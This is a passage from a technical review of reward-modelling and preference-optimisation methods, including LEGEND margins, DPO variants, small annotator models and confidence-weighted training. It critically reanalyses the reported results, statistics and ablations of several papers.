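Training treats d_w as a fixed number when it updates the model, because otherwise it could reduce the loss by shrinking or even reversing the weaker gap. Suppose both wasp pairs start with a gap of 0.5, which gives the petrol pair a gradient weight of 0.5. If the broom pair's gap grows to 2 while the petrol pair's stays at 0.5, the petrol pair's weight rises to 0.82, so training pushes harder to widen its gap.

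Chittepu and colleagues tested this in DPO. To keep training stable, they limited the margin to a fixed range and calculated it with a slowly updated copy of the model. They used twice as many comparisons as preference pairs. In the main version, they chose the pairs for each comparison at random.

In the first experiment, the comparisons came from the differences between UltraFeedback's AI-generated scores. In the second, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons for a sample of 5,000 preference pairs. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. The rank correlation compares the trained model's gaps with the UltraFeedback score differences, and the win rate is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

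| Experiment | Training method | Rank correlation | RewardBench overall | RewardBench safety | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based comparisons | Plain DPO | 0.30 | 75.5 | 71.5 | 11.7% |
| | Score margin subtracted | 0.35 | 77.5 | 75.7 | 12.4% |
| | Loss multiplied by score margin | 0.35 | 77.1 | 75.5 | 11.0% |
| | Comparisons of preferences | 0.37 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 14.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini comparisons | Plain DPO | 0.14 | 73.1 | 64.1 | 7.7% |
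| | Score margin subtracted | 0.12 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 10.4% |
| | Loss multiplied by score margin | 0.17 | 73.5 | 64.9 | 8.1% |
| | Comparisons of preferences | 0.16 | 73.6 | 62.5 | 11.1% |

With score-based comparisons, the method had the best result in every column, leading by more than 6 points on safety. With comparisons from GPT-4.1-mini, its overall accuracy was about the same as plain DPO's, but its safety accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The policy model still produced better answers than with plain DPO, but its lead over the subtracted margin on AlpacaEval 2 was within the uncertainty. The lead was larger, 62.2% to 56.9%, when the reward model UltraRM compared each method's answers with plain DPO's. UltraRM was trained on UltraFeedback too, so this evaluation is not very independent.

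The first experiment can't show that comparisons are more reliable than grades, because its comparisons were calculated from the same scores as the margins they outperformed and contain less information than those scores. The improvement must come from how the loss uses the information. One likely reason is that each comparison trains the model only on the pair with the stronger preference. When pairs are matched at random, the model trains on a pair near the top of the ranking in almost every comparison that includes it, and on a pair near the bottom in almost none, so the method largely ignores weak preferences.

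Chittepu and colleagues also tried having every pair appear equally often as the stronger one. This raised accuracy on UltraFeedback's test pairs from 71.2% with plain DPO to 80.0%, but lowered it on RewardBench's reasoning questions from 75.9% to 69.8%. The resulting policy model gave worse answers than the one trained with random pairing. The researchers attribute this to fitting weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

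None of these labels came from people, so the claim that people can compare preferences more consistently than they can grade them still needs a direct test. Having people make these comparisons would also cost more, because two comparisons per preference pair mean reading four pairs for every one in the dataset. At the 20 cents a pair that Feng and colleagues paid, labelling each pair in the dataset would cost about 80 cents.

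Comparisons might be more useful for testing an annotator than for labelling a whole dataset. People could judge which of two response pairs differs more in harmfulness, and researchers could check whether LEGEND's raw projections rank the two pairs in the same order. Guessing would score 50%, and the result would not depend on the number of bins or on how the experts use a scale.

### Small models checked against human labels

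LEGEND was not trained on human grades, so fine-tuning it on a few might improve its agreement with people. Wang and Lee (2026), in *More Human, More Efficient*, tried such fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. They compressed it to 4-bit precision and trained it to write scores from −2 to 2 for six criteria, including accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The data consisted of 97 questions about the Singapore Prison Service, each with seven answers from different small models. Experts provided two sets of scores for every answer.

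Wang and Lee measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Their model reached 0.577. The best of the four OpenAI models they tested, GPT-5 mini, reached 0.246 without examples or fine-tuning. The difference is 0.33, although the paper's abstract gives it as 0.23.

The alpha of 0.577 is probably too high. Wang and Lee expanded the dataset by rewording the prompts, reordering their parts and masking some words before splitting it into training and test sets. Different versions of the same answer could therefore appear in both sets, so the model could have learned the test answers' scores during training. Without this expansion, its alpha was 0.43 to 0.44, which is still well above GPT-5 mini's. The comparison also favours the fine-tuned model because it could learn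 how strictly these particular experts graded.

The result makes it plausible that a very small annotator can learn a specific set of human criteria from a few hundred graded answers. To get a margin, someone would have to subtract one answer's score from the other's, which combines the errors in both scores. None of the six criteria concerned harm.

A similar mistake in splitting the data had a much larger effect in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin trained small classifiers on the hidden states of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times for each token, to predict which answer people preferred in HH-RLHF. The first version reported 95.2% accuracy for a nonlinear classifier and 84.5% for a linear probe. The third version corrected these to 64.7% and 61.5%.

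The nonlinear classifier learned to favour whichever answer came first. Its training data had the answers in random order, but the test always put the preferred answer first. When Kirin reversed the order, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2%. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the classifier chose the first answer in both orders. Averaging the scores over both orders removed the bias and gave an accuracy of 64.7%.

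The linear probe's error was closer to Wang and Lee's. Kirin had represented each pair by two rows, the difference between its hidden states and the same difference with the sign reversed, and split the rows at random between training and test sets. A probe that had learned one row automatically got the reversed row right. Keeping both rows in the same set removed this advantage.

A third mistake made the second version's result too low. The software shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, where the two answers in an HH-RLHF pair appear. As a result, 615 of 8,000 test pairs became identical and counted as errors. LEGEND doesn't train on preference pairs and processes each answer separately, so the first two mistakes can't affect its projections. The third could, because two identical inputs would get a projection of exactly zero.

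The corrected accuracies of 61% to 65% are close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues found between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, so noisy labels may explain much of the shortfall. The accuracies are also well above the 51.8% that Kirin got by always choosing the longer answer. But they measure only which answer people preferred, not how strongly they preferred it.

Kirin also tested whether it helps to read both answers together, as LRHP does, instead of scoring each separately, as LEGEND does. A network that read both was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.9% for one that scored them separately. The 95% range for the difference was 0.0 to 1.4 points, and two further comparisons found no advantage to reading both together. LEGEND therefore probably loses little by scoring each answer separately.

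## Do reward models trained on these margins choose better?

LEGEND's margins agree only weakly with human grades, but they could still help a reward model pick the safer answer. Feng and colleagues trained the same reward models with and without the margins, and counted how often each one scored the chosen answer above the rejected one on held-out pairs. The margins raised this accuracy in all 14 comparisons, but most of the gains are small, and further experiments in the paper suggest that much of the improvement is noise.

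### The main experiment

The seven reward models have between 410 million and 7 billion parameters. Three come from Pythia, a family of open research models; three are Qwen chat models from Alibaba; and one is the 7B chat version of Llama 2. Each was trained separately on each dataset, then tested on 662 pairs from HH-RLHF or 1,000 from Safe-RLHF.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues also trained reward models with margins from ensembles of one, two and three reward models. The table shows each reward model's accuracy without margins, and the gain in percentage points from LEGEND's margins and from the three-model ensemble's.

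| Reward model | HH-RLHF: no margin | LEGEND | Ensemble | Safe-RLHF: no margin | LEGEND | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 69.27 | +3.65 | +0.76 | 53.56 | +0.17 | −1.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 70.93 | +1.99 | +2.50 | 57.88 | +1.75 | +5.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 72.82 | +1.53 | +1.47 | 58.09 | +5.39 | +4.88 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 72.35 | +0.14 | +1.09 | 64.14 | +0.20 | +0.86 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 72.49 | +0.28 | +0.10 | 68.81 | +0.55 | +0.96 |
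| Qwen 4B | 72.40 | +0.33 | +1.51 | 68.34 | +1.31 | +1.37 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.66 | +1.04 | +2.81 | 68.84 | +2.04 | +1.53 |

The paper overstates these results. It claims that every kind of margin beat training without margins, always by at least 1 point, but six of LEGEND's 14 gains are below 1 point, and five of the 42 ensemble results are worse than training without margins. Nearly half of LEGEND's total gain on Safe-RLHF also comes from one reward model, Pythia 2.8B. The other six gained 1.0 point on average.

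The main table of the conference version leaves out the Qwen models, which makes a considerable difference to the averages:

| Source of margins | HH-RLHF: four models | HH-RLHF: all seven | Safe-RLHF: four models | Safe-RLHF: all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGEND | 2.05 | 1.28 | 2.34 | 1.63 |
| One reward model | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.52 | 1.07 |
| Two reward models | 1.23 | 0.93 | 1.17 | 1.14 |
| Three reward models | 1.89 | 1.46 | 2.62 | 1.95 |

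The three Qwen models gained only 0.25 points on average from LEGEND's margins on HH-RLHF and 0.69 on Safe-RLHF. Across all seven models, the three-model ensemble is slightly ahead of LEGEND on both datasets. It also beats LEGEND in eight of the 14 comparisons, so LEGEND's main advantage over the ensemble is its speed.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

Feng and colleagues report a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. LEGEND differed significantly from no margin on both datasets (p < 0.05), but not from the three-model ensemble.

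The paper doesn't specify exactly what its significance test compared. The test can't have used only the four reward models in the main table, because four differences can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125. Seven positive differences out of seven give 0.016, so the test probably used all seven reward models.

The seven results aren't independent, because all seven reward models share the same margins, training pairs and test pairs. This makes the p-value of 0.016 less convincing. If the 662 HH-RLHF test pairs happen to suit LEGEND, they can raise all seven results. The test therefore shows that the gain is consistent across reward models on this data, but it is weaker evidence that the gain would hold on new data. The lack of a significant difference from the ensemble also doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, because seven comparisons could easily miss a difference of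 half a point.

The uncertainty can be roughly estimated from the size of the test sets. An accuracy of 73% on 662 pairs has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and an accuracy of 64% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.5. If two reward models were tested on separate samples of this size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of more than 2 points, which is larger than most of the gains.

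The comparison is more precise than that because both reward models score the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 1,000 Safe-RLHF pairs, and the model trained with margins is right on 60 of those. Its accuracy is then 2 points higher, with a standard error of 1.0, and that gain is just large enough to be statistically significant. If they disagree on 200 pairs, the standard error rises to 1.4, and the same gain could easily be due to chance.

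The paper doesn't give the number of disagreements. If the disagreement rate were 10%, three of LEGEND's 14 gains would be individually significant: Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, and Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 on Safe-RLHF. At 20%, the Llama 2 gain would no longer be significant.

These calculations account only for randomness in the choice of test pairs. Training adds more, because the order of the data and the initial values of the scoring layer can change the result. Repeated runs would measure this, but Feng and colleagues mention none. Accuracy on 1,000 pairs should be a multiple of 0.1%, so figures such as 53.56% must be averages or come from a different number of pairs. They could be averages over repeated runs, but averaging accuracy over batches of unequal size would also produce such figures.

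### Removing parts of the method

Feng and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or change one part of a method to measure its contribution. They trained the three Pythia models and Llama 2 on margins without the projection, without binning, and with 3, 5, 7 or 10 bins, using the 7B and 13B annotators. The table gives the average gain over training without a margin.

| Margins | 7B annotator: HH-RLHF | 7B annotator: Safe-RLHF | 13B annotator: HH-RLHF | 13B annotator: Safe-RLHF |
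|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.67 | −1.04 | −0.12 | −0.39 |
| No binning | 1.39 | 0.27 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 3 bins | 0.07 | 1.69 | 1.49 | −0.61 |
| 5 bins | 1.30 | 1.99 | 1.17 | 0.57 |
| 7 bins | 1.21 | −0.01 | 1.52 | 0.01 |
| 10 bins | 2.05 | 2.34 | 1.36 | −0.11 |

The projection has the strongest evidence behind it. Margins without it, which presumably use the plain distance between the two hidden states, did worse in all four columns than both LEGEND's ten-level margins (by 1.6 points on average) and projected margins without binning. The drops quoted in the paper's text for Safe-RLHF understate this result because they are measured against training with no margin. For Pythia 1.4B, the quoted drop is 3.99 points, but accuracy fell 5.74 points, from 59.63% with LEGEND to 53.89% without the projection.

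The evidence for binning is much weaker. The paper states that binning adds at least 1.42 points, but that figure is the gain from three bins over no binning in one column, the 7B annotator on Safe-RLHF, where seven bins did slightly worse than no binning. Across the table, binning helped in six of 16 cases and hurt in ten, and the average difference is zero. With the 13B annotator on Safe-RLHF, unbinned margins gave the best result.

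Feng and colleagues also conclude that small reward models do better with few bins and large ones with many, but their results only partly support this. On Safe-RLHF, Pythia 410M did best with five bins and Llama 2 with ten, which fits the conclusion. On HH-RLHF, however, Pythia 410M did best with ten and Llama 2 with seven. With the 13B annotator on Safe-RLHF, Llama 2 did best with only three.

The 13B annotator did badly on Safe-RLHF, where ten bins lowered the average accuracy by 0.11 points. Its margins made two of the four reward models worse than no margin. On HH-RLHF, however, its gain averaged 1.4 points across the four bin counts, compared with 1.2 for the 7B annotator. This is a further problem for the advice to choose the annotator with the lower kurtosis, since the 13B annotator's kurtosis was much higher than the 7B annotator's on HH-RLHF too.

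### The choice of ten bins

With the 7B annotator on Safe-RLHF, Pythia 2.8B scored 58.18% with seven bins and 63.48% with ten, and the average gain across the four reward models rose from −0.01 to 2.34 points. Switching from seven to ten bins should have little effect on accuracy, because the margins stay almost the same. Under the paper's binning rule, no pair's margin differs by more than 0.13 between the two, which changes its gradient weight by about 0.03 at most.

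This difference is hard to explain except by randomness in training. If so, rerunning LEGEND with a different random seed could change a single reward model's accuracy by several points, and the large gain for Pythia 2.8B may be partly luck.

Ten bins gave the 7B annotator its best average on both datasets. Feng and colleagues mention no validation set (separate data for choosing settings), and the ablations use the same test accuracy as the main results. If they picked ten bins based on these results, the reported gains are too high, because the best of several noisy results usually owes something to luck. Averaging over all four bin counts avoids most of this problem and gives gains of 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 1.5 on Safe-RLHF for the four reward models, instead of 2.05 and 2.34.

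The bin ablations did not include the Qwen models, so their gains of 0.25 and 0.69 points may be closer to what a new reward model would gain. Alternatively, Qwen chat models may have less to learn from margins because they have already had some alignment training, although Llama 2's chat version has had a lot of it and still gained 1.04 and 2.04 points.

### Would any margins have helped?

On Safe-RLHF, the ensemble's margins are almost uncorrelated with LEGEND's and agree with human grades no better than chance. Still, both sets improved accuracy by similar amounts. If margins helped by giving the reward model information about how severe each difference is, the better measure of severity should have helped more.

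LEGEND's margins may help because any positive margin helps a little. Giving every pair LEGEND's average margin of 0.55 would apply about the same overall push without any information about individual pairs, but the ablations don't include this control. The margins without projection come closest, and their poor results suggest that the content of the margins matters. But those margins are also on a different scale from LEGEND's, and the scale alone could have caused the harm.

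The two methods may also help for different reasons, since only the ensemble can give negative margins to pairs whose labels look wrong.

An independent group could settle much of this with little computing time, since Feng and colleagues have published the margins for both datasets, including the continuous values from before binning. The group could train Pythia 2.8B on Safe-RLHF without margins, with LEGEND's margins, and with the same margins shuffled among the pairs, with five random seeds each. Training one such model and using it to annotate the data took 38 minutes on the original machine, so all 15 runs would take less than ten hours. If the shuffled margins worked as well as the real ones, the gain would not come from the information about severity in the margins.

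### Choosing among many answers

Feng and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to test whether their reward models choose better answers. A 6-billion-parameter Pythia policy model generated 32, 64, 128 or 256 answers to each of 100 questions from the Safe-RLHF test set. Reward models trained with and without LEGEND's margins each picked one answer, and GPT-4 judged which of the two was more harmless.

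With 128 or 256 samples, LEGEND's win rate for Pythia 2.8B and Qwen 4B was 7 to 14 points higher than that of reward models trained without margins. The paper also reports that LEGEND beat the three-model ensemble by 3 points in all cases.

With 100 questions, even a 14-point lead is uncertain. Suppose LEGEND wins 41 comparisons, loses 27 and ties 32, a share of ties close to that reported for Pythia 2.8B at large n. The 95% range for its lead is then about 14 ± 16 points, so the true lead could be zero. The 3-point advantage over the ensemble is far too small to measure with this test. Results for different values of n and different reward models add some support, but less than separate experiments would, because they all use the same questions.

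Ties became less common as n grew. For Pythia 2.8B, ties between LEGEND and no margin fell from 44% to 31%. GPT-4 was instructed to avoid ties unless the answers were exactly the same, so most ties are probably cases where both reward models picked the same answer, which is less likely when they have more answers to choose from.

With 32 or 64 samples, LEGEND sometimes lost. Feng and colleagues read these cases and found that its reward model tended to pick harmless but irrelevant answers. GPT-4 preferred the other reward model's answer, which was more relevant though possibly harmful. In the wasp nest example, this would mean choosing a remark about the weather over the advice to use a broom.

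The only criterion in GPT-4's prompt was harmlessness, so the irrelevant answers should have won. GPT-4 seems to have used criteria that weren't in the prompt. The win rates are therefore harder to interpret at every value of n, because they measure some mixture of harmlessness and usefulness.

It's also unclear why irrelevant answers should be a problem mainly at small n. Choosing the top answer from 256 selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly, so a bias towards evasive answers should become more visible. A larger pool might contain more answers that are both safe and relevant, but the reward model would still have to score them above the evasive ones. The pattern may be due to chance, since there were so few questions.

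Feng and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and too unlikely to converge. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main ways margins could affect a policy model, which is through the size of the scores.

### Labels from simple rules

Much cruder labels than LEGEND's can also help, but only in some circumstances. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses simple rules instead of a language model to label which answer is better. Some rules favour the answer that is longer, has a more positive tone or contains more numbers. For HH-RLHF, other rules favour the answer with fewer offensive words.

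A program called Snorkel uses a small set of original labels to estimate how reliable each rule is, then combines the rules into a probability that one answer is better. Hauptvogel and colleagues added the most confidently labelled pairs to the original labelled pairs and trained a small reward model on both. The table shows the best result in each setting. The F1 score should be close to accuracy here, since each pair is a choice between two answers.

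| Dataset | Original labels | F1 without added pairs | Best F1 with added pairs | Pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.50 | 57.65 | 956 |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.14 | 56.01 | 988 |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.78 | 54.69 | 2,432 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.14 | 54.06 | 1,051 |
| UltraFeedback | 4,838 | 64.30 | 64.73 | 476 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,419 | 61.43 | 63.42 | 1,890 |
| UltraFeedback | 968 | 58.12 | 60.77 | 2,106 |

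The extra pairs helped when original labels were scarce, but the benefit shrank or disappeared as the number of original labels grew. Adding too many extra pairs lowered the score. With 14,472 original HH-RLHF labels, using all 130,248 available extra pairs reduced it from 59.50 to 52.09. The gains in the table are somewhat too high because each is the best of several attempts on the same evaluation set.

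The accuracy of the added labels seems to matter as much as the size of the dataset. The combined rules matched the original label on only 53% of HH-RLHF pairs and 57% of UltraFeedback pairs. They matched it on 64% of pairs in a version of UltraFeedback with recalculated ratings, where the added pairs still raised the score by 1.9 points when there were 5,726 original labels.

In another experiment, Hauptvogel and colleagues had two 7-billion-parameter models write pairs of answers to new prompts, then labelled the pairs with rules calibrated on the 898 MT-bench training pairs. Adding these pairs raised the F1 score from 71.23 to 78.24. But the evaluation set had only 386 pairs, and the score jumped between about 72 and 78 as the number of added pairs changed.

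Snorkel's confidence would make a poor margin on HH-RLHF. In the setting with 7,236 original labels, Snorkel gave about half of the remaining pairs a confidence of at least 90%. If that confidence were justified, its labels would be right at least 70% of the time overall, far more than the 53% observed.

The added HH-RLHF labels stopped helping on training sets about as large as LEGEND's. But LEGEND keeps the human preference order, while the rules often reverse it, so the rules can do much more damage.

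### Hidden-state rewards in policy training

A model's hidden states can also indicate which response is preferred and how strongly. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used the policy model's own hidden states, so they needed no separate annotator. They used safety preferences from PKU's data to train a linear classifier on each layer's hidden state at the last token, then combined the classifiers into one score.

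The policy model then generated several answers to each safety prompt, and the scores determined which answers were labeled chosen and rejected. In DPO training, the score difference set a soft target for each pair, much as in MMPO. Deng and colleagues kept updating the classifiers as the policy model changed, so the targets could change during training.

They used two safety classifiers to measure the share of unsafe answers on three sets of harmful or risky prompts. For Llama 2 7B, ordinary DPO on PKU's original pairs gave an average of 25.7%. DPO on the new pairs lowered this to 22.8%, and adding the soft targets lowered it to 21.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from the new pairs and a third from the soft targets. The soft targets helped on two of the prompt sets but raised the share of unsafe answers on the third, Do-Not-Answer, according to both classifiers.

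The complete method helped Llama 2 13B less, lowering the unsafe share only from 25.7% to 24.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the paper reports a fall from 10.8% to 5.9%, but the six results behind the 5.9% figure average 7.2%. Two of those six are identical to the results for ordinary DPO, which may be a copying error.

A method that used a separate 7B reward model and fresh samples in every round of training reached 17.1% for Llama 2 7B, but it needed about 300 times as much computation. The method that needed less computation lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 45.9% to 43.5%, while ordinary DPO left it unchanged. Deng and colleagues call this decline acceptable.

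They found that averaging the hidden states over all tokens, instead of using only the last one, made the scores much worse at picking safe answers in best-of-n sampling. On red-team prompts from Anthropic, using the last token lowered the share of unsafe answers from 32.5% to 18.7%, according to one judge, while averaging lowered it only to 31.6%. This supports LEGEND's use of the last token.

In two-dimensional plots, Deng and colleagues saw a clearer separation between safe and unsafe answers with the 13B Llama 2 model than with the 7B. But when they used the hidden-state scores for best-of-n sampling, the share of unsafe answers fell from 41.1% to 25.1% with the 7B model and only from 38.4% to 36.3% with the 13B. LEGEND's 13B annotator also did poorly on PKU's data despite a clear separation in the plots, so such plots are not a reliable way to choose an annotator.

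## Can a small annotator replace most human preference labels?

LEGEND removes the need for people to grade pairs, but they still have to mark the better answer in each one. A small model can take over most of this labeling if it is first trained on human labels for some of the pairs. Two papers report that policy models trained on the resulting labels perform as well as or better than those trained on human labels. The claim that they perform better depends heavily on how the researchers measured success.

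### Scoring an answer by how training changed its probability

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used OPT-125M as their annotator, a model with 125 million parameters from Meta's open OPT family. They kept the human labels for one part of HH-RLHF, including both harmless and helpful pairs, and hid them for the rest. They fine-tuned the annotator on the chosen answers in the labelled part, which gives a model called π_w^SFT (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning). They then trained it with DPO on the same pairs, which gives π_w. The annotator's score for an answer y to a prompt x is

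$$r_w(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_w^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes that answer and β is a constant, here 0.1.

Suppose DPO raises the log-probability of the pest controller answer from −60 to −54 and lowers that of the petrol answer from −40 to −43. The scores are 0.6 and −0.3, so the annotator marks the pest controller answer as chosen, with a difference of 0.9. The petrol answer is still more probable, perhaps because it is shorter, but dividing by the earlier probability removes that advantage.

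Tao and Li used only the order of the scores, not the size of the difference. They trained some policy models with DPO on the annotator's labels and others on the hidden human labels for the same pairs, then scored the models' answers with a larger reward model built on Mistral-7B. With OPT-1.3B as the policy model, the average score was 4.84 with the annotator's labels and 4.63 with human labels, up from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning. With Mistral-7B as the policy model, the averages were 7.90 and 7.19. Two other annotators of similar size, GPT-Neo-125M and Pythia-160M, gave results between 0.08 below and 0.82 above those for human labels.

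The lead for OPT-1.3B could easily be chance. When Tao and Li repeated the experiment with five other splits of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs were independent, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.23. GPT-4 also compared the answers on 100 prompts for each of five policy models, and the win rates were all close to 50%. These results suggest that the annotator's labels are about as useful as human ones. The annotator's labels also held up fairly well when only a sixteenth of the data had human labels.

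The larger annotators, OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 8B, produced nearly the same results as OPT-125M when trained in the same way. OPT-125M did better than GPT-4 in some cases, but GPT-4 had only a written prompt, while the other annotators were trained on thousands of labels from this dataset. The comparison is good evidence for training an annotator on the task, but it doesn't show that OPT-125M is a better judge of answers than GPT-4.

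### Where the annotator disagrees with people

The annotator's labels matched the human ones on only 60.6% of pairs, about as often as crowdworkers agreed with each other in *BeaverTails*. To find out why the mismatches did so little harm, Tao and Li trained OPT-1.3B separately on the matching and mismatching pairs. They then repeated this with human labels after reversing 39.4% of them at random.

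| Labels | Pairs used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's | All | 4.84 |
| Annotator's | Only those that match human labels | 4.78 |
| Annotator's | Only those that contradict human labels | 4.01 |
| Human, 39.4% reversed at random | All | 3.91 |
| Human, 39.4% reversed at random | Only the unreversed ones | 4.57 |
| Human, 39.4% reversed at random | Only the reversed ones | 1.53 |

Randomly reversing labels lowered the score from 4.63 to 3.91, while the annotator's disagreements with people did not measurably lower it. Training only on labels that contradicted people still raised the score by 1.79 points. Part of that gain probably comes from the supervised fine-tuning before DPO, because even the answers these labels favored averaged 5.17, far above the untrained model's answers.

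Tao and Li also report that when the annotator disagreed with the human label, its choice was of higher quality nearly half the time. The Mistral-7B reward model, again the judge, scored the annotator's choice higher in 44.3% of the disputed pairs, and GPT-4 gave it a win rate of 46%. Neither judge is a person, and choosing at random in each disputed pair would be expected to score 50%, so the finding doesn't show that the annotator's judgement is better than people's. By the reward model's scores, people were right slightly more often in the disputed pairs, and across the whole dataset their labels would be right about 4.5 percentage points more often than the annotator's.

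A better explanation is that most of the disputed pairs are close. The two answers differed by an average of 2.27 points where the annotator and people agreed, but only 0.36 where they disagreed. Tao and Li also had GPT-4 judge 100 pairs of each kind ten times. The more popular answer got 84% of the votes on the agreed pairs and 66% on the disputed ones. Ten coin tosses would give an average majority of 62%, so GPT-4 was close to guessing on many of the disputed pairs. Getting such a pair wrong does little harm, because neither answer is much better than the other.

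### Using confidence as a weight

If the annotator's mistakes fall mostly on close pairs, its labels should be more reliable when the score difference is larger. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) uses this idea in a method called Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO). The method's annotator is in effect a small reward model, built from OPT-125M or Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on 30% of the human labels (20% in one experiment).

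This method worked better than Tao and Li's score. In Afzali and colleagues' own tests, the new annotators matched the human labels on 65% to 69% of harmless pairs and 63% to 64% of helpful ones. Annotators trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO reached only 55% to 57% and took twice as long to train. More labels or larger models added little. On harmless pairs, OPT-125M's accuracy rose from 62.6% with 10% of the labels to 67.2% with 30%, and was still 67.1% with 50%. Qwen's accuracy rose from 63.5% with 0.5 billion parameters to 67.1% with 7 billion. A version that read both answers together led to worse policy models than one that scored them separately.

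The annotator marks the answer with the higher score as chosen. If d is the difference between the two scores, the weight of the pair is

$$C = 2(\sigma(d) - 0.5)$$

A difference of 0.5 gives σ(d) = 0.62 and a weight of 0.24, and a difference of 2 gives σ(d) = 0.88 and a weight of 0.76. Since σ(d) is the annotator's estimate of the probability that its label is right, the weight C is the estimated probability of being right minus the estimated probability of being wrong, which is zero when the annotator rates its label as no better than a guess.

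Afzali and colleagues call this score well calibrated because it lies between 0 and 1, but an annotator is calibrated only if, for example, the labels to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, the annotator disagreed with people, yet the pair had a weight of 0.9999, which implies a one in 20,000 chance that the annotator was wrong. People often change their minds when they judge the same pair twice, so no annotator could justifiably be that sure of a human preference.

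### How a weight differs from a margin

The same difference d could serve as a margin instead. A weight scales a pair's influence on training, while a margin sets how large a score gap the loss asks for. With g for the gap between the policy model's own DPO scores, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{weight}} = -C \log \sigma(g), \qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(g - d)$$

The table shows how strongly each one pushes the two scores apart.

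| Loss | Policy model's gap | Push when d = 0.5 | Push when d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence weight | 0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Confidence weight | 2 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Margin | 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

With a weight, the confident pair's gradient is always about three times as large as the doubtful pair's. With a margin, the ratio starts at 1.4 and rises to 2.7 as the reward gaps grow, because the doubtful pair gets closer to its target gap.

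Weights and margins differ most when the annotator can't tell two answers apart (d = 0). A weight of zero removes the pair from training, while a margin of zero leaves the plain loss, so the pair keeps its usual influence even though its label is a guess. A weight is therefore safer when the annotator also decides which answer is better. When people have already decided, a pair with a small margin still has a useful label, so there is less reason to discard it.

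Large differences get nearly the same weight. A difference of 4 gives a weight of 0.96 and a difference of 8 gives 0.999, whereas margins of 4 and 8 would require very different reward gaps.

The annotator also learns only from which answer people chose, so its confidence need not reflect severity. In the pair with a weight of 0.9999, the user wants to get away with not paying taxes. One answer is "You can download it from your browser", and the other recommends a website for the same unspecified thing. Both are nonsense, yet the annotator rates the first as better with near-total confidence. In another pair, the user asks how to hack into a bank account, and both answers suggest ways to steal money. The weight is only 0.06, which seems sensible because marking either answer as chosen would encourage crime.

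### Results on harmless and helpful data

Afzali and colleagues trained each policy model on the 70% of pairs not used to train the annotator. They measured success by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a reward model scores the trained model's answer higher than the answer the same model gave before preference training. The reward model came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), except on summaries, where they used an older one.

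An earlier version of the method kept only the pairs with the largest score differences instead of weighting pairs. The table shows its results alongside those for the weighted method and for human labels on the full dataset. The annotator was OPT-125M for the OPT policy model and Qwen2.5-0.5B for the Qwen policy model.

| Policy model and data | Human labels, same pairs | Annotator's labels | Most confident 30% | Confidence weights | Human labels, full dataset |
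|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, harmless | 66.2 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 69.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, helpful | 66.4 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| OPT-1.3B, both | 64.4 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 69.9 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | 65.1 | 66.9 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, helpful | 54.4 | 52.3 | 58.7 | 70.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both | 61.8 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 | 72.7 |

On harmless data, replacing the human labels with the annotator's labels added 1.2 and 1.8 points. Dropping the least confident 70% of pairs added another 4.9 and 3.7 points, and using weights instead of a cut-off added 0.6 and 1.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing which pairs to train on rather than from changing who labelled them.

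The same selection would work with human labels. Researchers could use the annotator's scores to find the 30% of pairs with the largest differences and keep the human labels for those pairs, or they could apply the weights to human labels. The paper doesn't include this comparison, which would show whether the annotator's labels are better. Lin and colleagues did something similar on HH-RLHF. They dropped pairs with small score gaps but kept the original labels, and their policy models also improved considerably.

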